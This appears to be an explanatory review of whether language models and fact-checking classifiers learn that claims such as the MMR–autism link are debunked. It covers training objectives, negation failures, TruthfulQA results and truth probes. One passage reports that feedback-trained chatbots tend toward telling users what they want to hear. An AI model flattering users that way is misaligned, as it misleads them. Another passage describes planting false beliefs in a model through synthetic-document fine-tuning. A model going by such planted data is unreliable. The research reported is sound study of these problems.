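# Whether machine-learned systems can recognise when a claim has been debunked

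## What it means to know that a claim has been debunked

A debunked claim is one that somebody put forward as true and others have since publicly refuted with good evidence. Text on almost any subject contains such claims, often without the refutation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from this text, as do many of the classifiers that sort claims into true and false for fact-checkers. Researchers want to find out whether either kind of system learns which claims have been debunked, or only how people usually word and continue them. Experiments can answer part of this question, but the answer also depends on what it would mean for a machine to know something.

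The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism shows how much there is to know about a single case. It took hold after a paper in the British medical journal The Lancet, *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998), described twelve children with bowel complaints and developmental disorders. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, parents or physicians had linked the onset of behavioural problems to the vaccine in eight of the children. The paper, as quoted in The Hospitalist, acknowledged that the bowel and behavioural problems "may have occurred together by chance". The press still reported the link widely, and vaccination rates in Britain and Ireland fell sharply.

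The claim was then discredited over twelve years. Other laboratories could not replicate the results, and a decade of research found no connection between the vaccine and autism, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Lancet Retracts Wakefield Article*. Ten of the thirteen authors disowned the paper in 2004, and the Sunday Times of London published details of biased recruitment and ethics questions, according to Science News' *Journal retracts flawed study linking MMR vaccine and autism*. On 28 January 2010, a panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, ruled on the case. Five days later, The Lancet's editors fully withdrew the paper in *Retraction* (2010).

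Somebody who knows this case well can say what the paper reported, that the causal claim is false, that the journal retracted the paper, and why. People tend to get the reason for the retraction wrong. The editors named two false statements in particular, that the children were "consecutively referred" and that a local ethics committee had "approved" the investigations. They wrote nothing about whether MMR causes autism. The evidence on that question came from the later studies, and it would hold even if the journal had never retracted the paper.

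### False, refuted, retracted, contested

A claim is false when it does not match the facts. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was already false in 1998, before anyone had run the studies that refuted it. People refute a claim by producing and publishing good evidence against it. Retraction is narrower and means that a journal formally withdraws a paper it published. A claim is contested when informed people still disagree about it because the evidence does not settle the matter.

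A journal may retract a paper for missing ethics approval or copied text even though its main result is correct, and other groups may since have confirmed that result. Many false results also appear in papers that have never been retracted. A system that had learned to equate "retracted" with "false" would judge Wakefield's paper correctly but misjudge both of these kinds of paper. For the same reason, studies that test models on retracted papers measure knowledge of the publication record more directly than knowledge of the world.

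The label "debunked" can also be premature. Early in 2020, many news outlets described the idea that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the US intelligence agencies to investigate it, and the idea became contested again. The claim's status had changed, although the facts about the virus's origin had not. A claim's status is its standing in the public record as established, contested, refuted or withdrawn. Because status depends on the date, a system could report the record of March 2020 faithfully and be wrong about the record of 2022.

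### Four abilities

Recognising a debunked claim involves at least four abilities, and a system may have some of them without the others.

1. Judging the claim false. Asked whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, the system answers no.
2. Recalling the claim's status. The system can report that later studies refuted the claim and that The Lancet withdrew Wakefield's paper in 2010.
3. Saying so unprompted. A parent asks for a schedule that delays the vaccine "because of the autism risk", and the system corrects the premise although nobody asked it to check.
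4. Dropping the claim from further inferences. Asked to forecast autism diagnoses in a region where vaccination has fallen, the system does not predict a decrease on that account.

A system might judge a claim false from general knowledge of biology without having encountered the refutation. It might also have a record of the retraction but no settled answer about the result. Dropping the claim from inferences is probably the most demanding of the four, and it is easy to overlook because a false claim can shape an answer that never states it.

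In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on documents describing a world in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the real inverse square law. The model then used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing that law, it could identify the law as false. Someone who gave the model only the second task would have concluded that it knew the law was false, although its physics answers did not show that knowledge.

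Any test must also include sound claims, because a system that answered "debunked" to everything would catch every debunked claim. Its only mistakes would be false alarms (sound claims or papers called debunked or retracted).

### How the systems learn

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. Each layer updates the embeddings of later tokens with information from earlier ones. From the final embedding, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in" (an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write, the program picks a likely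 token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and after each passage they adjust its internal numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training pushes down the quantity

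−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The formula has no term for truth. If the writer of a passage asserted that MMR causes autism, then "autism" was the right prediction.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For chatbots, fine-tuning usually includes a stage in which people rate several answers to the same prompt and the developers train the model toward the higher-rated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the resulting models as more conversational and better at "telling users what they want to hear". Raters can also reward accuracy if they can recognise it.

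A model's training gives it no information about events after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. A model with a cutoff of December 2009 could have learned about the studies that cleared the vaccine. However capable it was, though, it could not report the retraction closed-book, which means from training alone, without search or documents. A search-connected model, which fetches web pages or papers when it receives a question, could find the retraction notice in seconds, and its answer would then depend on what else it fetched.

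A classifier has the simpler job of assigning each input one of a few fixed labels, such as true or false. Developers collect statements, have people label them, and adjust the program until its output (often a number between 0 and 1) comes close to the labels. The labels give the classifier a direct signal about truth, which pretraining does not supply, but it may still learn something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that classifiers often pick up whatever feature happens to accompany the label in the training examples. If most of the false statements in a collection concern vaccines, for example, the classifier may learn to treat the word "vaccine" as a sign of falsehood and mislabel true statements about vaccines.

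### Whether learning word patterns can amount to knowing

Some researchers hold that no system trained this way could know that a claim is false, because it could not know anything. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and listens to the two people who live there. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of talk about trees well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then an islander invents a catapult and starts discussing it. According to the argument, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is or predict how it works. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could not understand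 what vaccines or children are.

Another argument starts from the training objective. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a bare language model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", since it models only which words are likely to follow which. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but people don't mean it literally when they say Wikipedia knew where Burundi is. Other critics call chatbot output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a chatbot's true and false sentences come from the same process, which developers built to produce convincing text. On this view, a chatbot that calls Wakefield's claim false has produced the usual continuation, and it would not be malfunctioning in any special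 sense if it called the claim true.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies and uses them to make that profit. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and as a by-product they came to track the truth at least some of the time. Similarly, tracking which statements are true might help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict for a system with some internal grasp of physics.

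They can also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers trained separate classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The classifiers were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In a further test, the training games covered only three of the four possible opening moves, and the model played equally well in games that began with the fourth. Simple recall of past games would not explain that result, so something in the network encoded the state of the board.

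How far this carries over to debunked claims is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein cite, against their own view, other researchers who suspect that the Othello model works out its moves from thousands of small one-off rules, which looks less like reasoning from a representation of the board. Othello is also an easier case because the board fixes which moves are legal, whereas what people write depends on their beliefs as well as the facts. To predict the text of an anti-vaccine leaflet, a model does better to represent the writer's opinions than the findings of epidemiology. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some settings put little or no pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. They also leave room for a sceptic to argue that a model might track something like truth without its internal states amounting to a model of the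 world.

The argument from training objectives does not seem to prove that models cannot track truth, but rejecting it does not show that any particular model tracks the truth of any particular claim.

The octopus objection is harder to answer. Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong judgment about what the octopus could represent. They suggest that a capable enough octopus might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see, and they note that many current models take in images as well as text. The objection is somewhat weaker for debunked claims, because a claim's status is a fact about what people have published, tested and withdrawn, and nearly all of that is text. An octopus with no idea what measles feels like could still learn from the cable that the islanders had stopped believing a claim about it, and on what grounds.

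### Belief by behaviour and belief by representation

If models might have beliefs, we need to decide what would count as evidence of them. In one tradition, associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

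They worked in three domains: deciding whether patients should have a test for chronic kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each domain they took 500 cases and put 16 different requests to a model about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision, others for a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers, and that it governed each yes-or-no decision j by a simple rule:

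logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here a_j = 1 means that the model takes the action, α_j captures how cautious its answers to that request are, and β_j captures how sensitive they are. The number z represents a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but the rate was much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

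*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Freedman and Toni, who found that models cannot report their confidence in a way that satisfies basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder answer that people break those axioms too, and that any single reply is best treated as a noisy measurement of the underlying belief. That is a fair reply, but their cases call for a judgment about a patient or a game described in the prompt, whereas a debunked claim is something a model carries over from training. A model can also be coherent but wrong. If it were sure Wakefield was right, and answered accordingly sixteen times out of sixteen, it would appear to hold a belief just as much as a model that was sure he was wrong.

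Herrmann and Levinstein, in their 2024 paper on standards, doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts and so give them a reason to reveal what they think. Nobody can pay a model, and it is unclear that it would care about the money. On the other hand, researchers can read every number inside it and change any of them. So Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal marker of truth, and they set four standards for calling such a marker belief-like:

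- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model ought to get right, the marker mostly agrees with the facts.
- Coherence: the marker respects logic and survives rewording. If it has "Paris is in France" as true, it has "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same marker works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marker in producing its output, so that altering the marker alters the answer.

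Accuracy alone cannot show that a system knows a claim is false. On any list of settled facts, being true coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by the scientific community or believed by most Westerners. The overlap is almost complete for debunked claims, because they are listed as debunked when authoritative sources call them false. A truth probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones) could therefore be detecting official disapproval while its builders believe it detects falsehood.

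*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their internal activity along the direction the probe had found reliably changed what they did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity appeared when the probes had been trained on varied data. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results as support for ascribing beliefs to the models under some standard philosophical accounts. However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors and concluded that such tools cannot yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

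Those who prefer behavioural evidence can reply that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for millennia without looking inside anyone's head, a point that Herrmann and Levinstein grant. The behavioural evidence has also grown since 2024, when the two wrote that language models do no long-term planning. Goldstein and Levinstein now point to coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test software, and revise the plan when something fails. They still leave open whether such agents have beliefs. A user sets the agent's goal, each session starts from a blank slate, and small changes in a prompt can shift the agent's behaviour, all of which makes it harder to say that the agent is a single, stable believer.

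### What "belief" means from here on

Knowledge requires more than belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that even a justified true belief may not be knowledge, and it is far from obvious what would justify a language model in believing anything. Belief is easier to work with, so this report says that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, uses it in inference and maintains it when challenged. "Believes" is shorthand for that pattern and implies no view on whether models are conscious.

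The definition stays close to how Slocum and colleagues measured belief, and one of their comparisons shows why asserting and using a claim are not enough to count as believing it. They tried to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. One method was to place persuasive instructions before the conversation. Models prompted this way acted on many of the planted facts in later tasks, but often gave them up when a second model argued against them for four turns. The other method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Facts planted this way mostly survived the same argument, except for some that flatly contradicted basic knowledge of the world. By the working definition, the fine-tuned models believed the facts that survived,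 while the prompted models only acted as if the planted facts were true.

Slocum and colleagues also checked whether a model's internal representation of a planted fact resembled its representations of true ones. Such evidence can strengthen or weaken the case that a model believes a claim, but it is not part of the definition, because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many of the chatbots people consult.

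Having a belief is also different from reporting somebody else's. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) starts from work in which Suzgun and colleagues reported that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. For example, a father might tell a chatbot that he believes a vaccine caused his son's autism, and then ask it what he believes. The correct answer is that he believes the vaccine caused it. If the chatbot only tells him the claim is false, it is right about the claim but has not answered his question.

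## How training on text mixes claims with their refutations

Pretraining handles a false claim and its refutation in the same way. In either case, developers adjust the model to reduce the sum given earlier,

−Σ log p(next token | preceding text).

To see which predictions make this sum smallest, suppose that a certain opening occurs many times in the training text. Writers continue it one way in a fraction q of cases and another way in the rest, and nothing earlier in the passage shows which it will be. If the model gives the first continuation a probability p, its average loss at that point is

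−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero when p = q. The best-fitting model therefore gives each continuation a probability equal to the frequency with which writers chose it, whether or not those writers were right.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. A training collection contains 1,000 passages on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. In 700 of them, all posts on a parenting forum, the writer asserts that it does. In the other 300, all pages from health agencies, the writer refutes the claim. To keep the sums simple, each passage ends with a one-word verdict on the claim, "true" or "false". A perfectly fitted model then makes these predictions (the losses use natural logarithms):

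| Text before the verdict | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the source | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Signs of the forum | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Signs of a health agency | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A model that gave "false" a probability of 0.99 everywhere would be right about the vaccine, but its average loss would be 3.23, more than five times that of the model with no source cue. Further training on the same passages would lower the probability it gives the correct answer.

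Training favours learning the source cues because they cut the loss from 0.61 to zero. A model that has learned them has learned that health agencies reject the claim, which is a fact about the claim's status. That status is therefore a regularity in text that a model can learn like any other. The model's answer still depends on the context, however. If the wording of a question makes a forum post four times as likely as an agency page, the fitted model answers "true" with probability 0.8. A worried parent and an epidemiologist could ask the same question in their own words and get opposite answers.

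The prediction without a source cue also depends on how much each side publishes. If health agencies published another 1,100 pages, the predicted probability would fall from 0.70 to 0.33, even though the vaccine would be no safer. Real text is less neatly divided, because forum members argue with each other and agencies quote the claims they reject. Developers then change the predictions again through fine-tuning, which can be seen as making the agency's style of answer the default.

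In the example, truth has no advantage when both sides publish equally often. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this holds in real training in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million adjustable parameters) gave it 59 per cent, while smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share stayed at or slightly below half at every size.

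Krestnikov compared the correct solution with every error his generator could have produced. The more usual test compares it with a single error, and on that test the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87 per cent of the time. Most of that apparent success arises because the model spreads probability across many possible random errors, so each one has a low probability.

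Popular myths resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, because thousands of people repeat the same false statement and the supporting details fit together. If the result carries over, pretraining will tend to filter out scattered mistakes but keep consistent ones. Whether it does is quite uncertain. Training slightly favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. Real text also contains independent evidence about vaccines, which might favour the true answer in ways his mathematical problems could not.

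### Why refutations teach less than they might

A refutation usually restates the claim it rejects. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" has all the main words of the original claim, in the same order. A model that mostly learns which words occur together will learn much the same thing from both sentences. To learn the difference, it must account for how "not" reverses the meaning, and early language models did this badly.

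Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, ran GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT through a range of negation tests. The models were often insensitive to the presence of a negation, did not capture what negating words mean, and failed to reason with negated statements. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that larger models did no better and sometimes did worse. Only instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, eased the problem. The same review describes a test by García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), who used about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues and that fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

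People also seldom write down what is not the case. Hardly anyone has had reason to write that lions do not live in the ocean, for example. Linguists and computer scientists call this kind of gap between the world and what people write about it reporting bias. Negated sentences are common, at 22.6 to 29.9 per cent of general text by one count, but writers tend to deny things that somebody might otherwise believe. Writers have explicitly denied famous myths many times, so the MMR claim is probably among the easiest cases for a model. If researchers quietly abandoned an obscure claim, there may be little text about it besides the original assertions.

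In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how these gaps affect a model's writing. They took 4,000 simple statements from a database of everyday knowledge, half true and half false, and tested models on each in two ways. In one task, models answered a yes-or-no question, such as "do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, they wrote a short factual sentence from keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean", where a correct sentence needed a "not". Models often answered "no" to the question but wrote that lions live in the ocean. The figures below cover only the false statements, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

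| Model | Correct yes-or-no answers (%) | Correct sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 80.8 | 28.2 |
| InstructGPT, second version | 84.7 | 61.4 |
| InstructGPT, third version | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 78.4 |

The original GPT-3 was the exception. It wrote correct sentences for 79.8 per cent of the false statements, but it did so by negating most statements, whether true or false.

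Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to word co-occurrence. They counted how often the two main terms of each statement appeared together in Wikipedia and another collection of sentences. When the terms appeared together most often, three of the strongest models did worse on false statements but better on true ones. For example, worms and birds are often mentioned in the same sentence, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. Every published refutation of the MMR claim also repeats "MMR" and "autism" together. Chen and colleagues did not test refutations, but their result suggests that refuting a claim could strengthen a model's association between its terms.

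The form of the prompt also mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced the keywords with a question and still asked for a full sentence, InstructGPT did almost as well as it had on yes-or-no answers. They attribute this to the many questions in text that are followed by "No, ...", which made the pattern familiar to the model. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score on false statements from 61.4 to 70.7 per cent but lowered its score on true ones from 88.9 to 84.3.

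These results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Even within the table, the gap between answering and writing shrinks from 53 points to 7. Chen and colleagues guess that human feedback made the difference, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers often want it to admit errors or contradict a false statement. The strongest chatbots probably no longer have the general trouble with negation seen in 2023, but wording can still matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation.

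### TruthfulQA and the popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the first large test of whether models had learned popular falsehoods. They distinguished two kinds of error. When GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123, it wrongly answered 14812 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When it was asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call the second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is probable given the training text. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

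The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right. They kept the remaining 437 and added 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get full marks by saying "No comment" every time. The researchers therefore also scored whether each answer was informative.

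The best model answered 58 per cent of questions truthfully, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative, against 87 per cent of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model did 17 per cent worse than one 60 times smaller. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3's answer, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, was true but unhelpful. Only the largest GPT-3 gave the superstition as its answer.

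Lin and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by oddly phrased questions or by a selection procedure that singled out GPT-3's particular weaknesses. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to choose the questions, also became less truthful with size. This is good evidence that the models had learned the falsehoods from people, as the worked example would predict for claims that more writers assert than deny.

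Size no longer has this effect. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, tested newer models on pairs of answers, one true and one false. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably came close to human performance, and the highest scorers were often the most capable models overall. Even models with only pretraining now seem to improve with size, although Evans and colleagues were unsure how far this holds when models write their own answers. Models with further training for truthfulness scored well above pretrained ones of similar general ability. The most likely explanation is that developers have taught models which of their learned answers to give, though larger models may also be better at separating what people say from what the evidence supports.

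High scores have made TruthfulQA less useful for comparing the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rate tests with an index that approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. TruthfulQA's index is 0.55, which they class as moderate. The gap is therefore only about three-quarters of its uncertainty, as estimated by a method that deliberately plays down the size of the test. Across a wider range of models, TruthfulQA still separates strong from weak. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and dropped four tests, not including TruthfulQA, because the top model barely beat the median one.

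A more serious difficulty is that a system can score fairly well without any information about the claims. An earlier multiple-choice version often listed several paraphrases of the same wrong answer, so a test-taker could find the right answer by picking the odd one out. One question asked whether water can be turned into wine, and offered three versions of "yes" and one "no". Evans and colleagues found little sign that models were using this pattern, but introduced the paired version as a precaution.

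The paired version has a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length, their hedging and the number of negating words. It never saw the questions and could not represent the answers' meaning, yet it picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Without the count of negating words, its accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. (Automated fact-checkers can exploit negating words too, as a later section describes.) Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs in which surface features most strongly indicated the true answer. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2 per cent, and the ranking of 14 open models changed little. The surface cues therefore seem to have made scores look more meaningful than they were, with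 less effect on which models came out ahead.

Negation naturally predicts truth here because the questions concern misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no". But a system inclined to deny everything would also do well, and the paired test has no matching set of sound claims to show how often it would wrongly reject them. The questions have also been public since 2021, and Evans and colleagues note that developers may train toward them or similar ones. A high score may then show that a model has learned these particular myths, but give little indication of how it would handle a claim that researchers refuted last year. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

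### Learning which sources to trust

In the worked example, the model could predict the next verdict from a source cue. It would be more useful if a model learned new claims more readily from sources that had proved reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether ordinary training can produce this behaviour.

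Researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names had been replaced with random strings. Some documents defined a string, such as by saying that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about the person, such as "What did xyz do? Queen." Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with tag A always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text and those with tag B never did, so the tags worked like the names of a reliable and an unreliable source.

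In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. When they then asked about the new strings, the model's answers drew more on the definitions with tag A, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. In the first stage, it had learned how much to learn from each source, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

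A source's apparent reliability could also outweigh evidence. In one variant, the tags indicated reliability correctly only 95 per cent of the time. The model then absorbed tag A's occasional wrong definitions more fully than tag B's occasional right ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. The Lancet was a leading journal when it published Wakefield's paper, and a model with this tendency might have absorbed his claim more readily because it appeared there.

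The cause of this habit is unclear. One hypothesis is that training on a reliable definition and training on its matching questions change the model's parameters in similar ways, so that later definitions with the same tag have more effect. The researchers found some evidence for this, but not enough to confirm it. They also trained probes to identify which tag had introduced a string from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, but the probes failed in the standard set-up. The model therefore probably does not use the source when it answers. It seems to have learned more from the reliable source during training, without retaining usable information about where each fact came from. If chatbots learn in the same way, one could correctly judge a claim false and still be unable to report who refuted it.

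In a side experiment on negation, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the meaningless tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly who a string stood for, the model made more use of the "is" statements than of the "is not" statements. When asked about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived, it did not. Here too, telling the model that a string did not stand for a person could leave an association between the two.

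These results all come from artificial data, and one of them doesn't fit the simple explanation. In one test, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. "Reliable" also had a narrow meaning in these experiments, which was that a source agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could support one another in the same way. Krestnikov found a related danger in larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. When the false answers followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct answer's share fell from 55% to 43%.

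A later paper, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), suggests that models trained on real-world images and text have built-in estimates of how credible news outlets are. These correlated with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, though some of the models' estimates were clear misjudgements. The comparison covered only eight outlets, and the website's ratings are contested.

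A model may also judge a source's reliability correctly and then fail to act on that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Learn2Discern, a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, with distinguishing this failure from a wrong estimate of reliability. Each prompt in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives a question with four options, a predictor's choice, and how often the predictor is right, so the model does not have to estimate reliability. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, then by Bayes' rule its choice should change the log-odds of that option by log(3r / (1 − r)). The change is zero at r = 25 per cent, and at r = 0 the model should rule the option out. Both models tested moved substantially toward the predictor's choice in each case, and a predictor that was right 1 per cent of the time swayed them more than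 one that was right 5 per cent of the time.

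## Whether models mark false claims as false internally

A model's answer can change with the wording of a question, so researchers cannot tell from its answers alone whether it has learned that a claim is false. They have therefore looked inside open models for a signal that separates false statements from true ones regardless of wording.

### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a truth probe, which researchers build in four steps.

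1. They collect statements that they can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. They run each statement through the language model and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. The record, h, is a list of several thousand numbers. Activity at an earlier word could not reflect the words that follow it.
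3. They fit a formula that turns h into a probability that the statement is true: p(true | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).
4. They test the formula on statements about a subject that the training set left out.

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. If w·h + b is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers often call a truth direction. The fourth step is there because a probe that had learned only facts about cities would be no use for claims about vaccines.

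### Early probes and their critics

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported good results with probes on a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their probes were small neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns than the formula above. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals and inventions, and they trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30B, and their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

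A probe that classified 82 per cent of ordinary science statements correctly managed only 37 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would give about 50. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised this only to 57 per cent. The first probe had probably learned something closer to whether the main words of a sentence belong together, which "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without the negation.

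Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to reduce

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the formula is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. On LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both conditions but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At two of the three layers they tried, the probes had learned which sentence contained the "not". Better data would not fully solve this, because a probe for whether a claim is "true and commonly believed" would fit the formula as well as a probe for truth. The probabilities that a claim has and lacks that property also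 add up to 1.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered some of these objections. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their opposites, and ran them through three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words correctly. The smallest model tended to group number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Probes transferred better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites.

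They then tested whether the model used what the probes had found. They asked it to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activity while it processed a false statement. A score of 0 meant that this had no effect, and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction drawn from the average false statement about cities to the average true one scored 0.85. The reverse change, from true to false, scored 0.97. A direction found by fitting the sigmoid formula to the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the Spanish statements about as well as the first direction did.

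A probe can be accurate while relying on information the model itself barely uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions.

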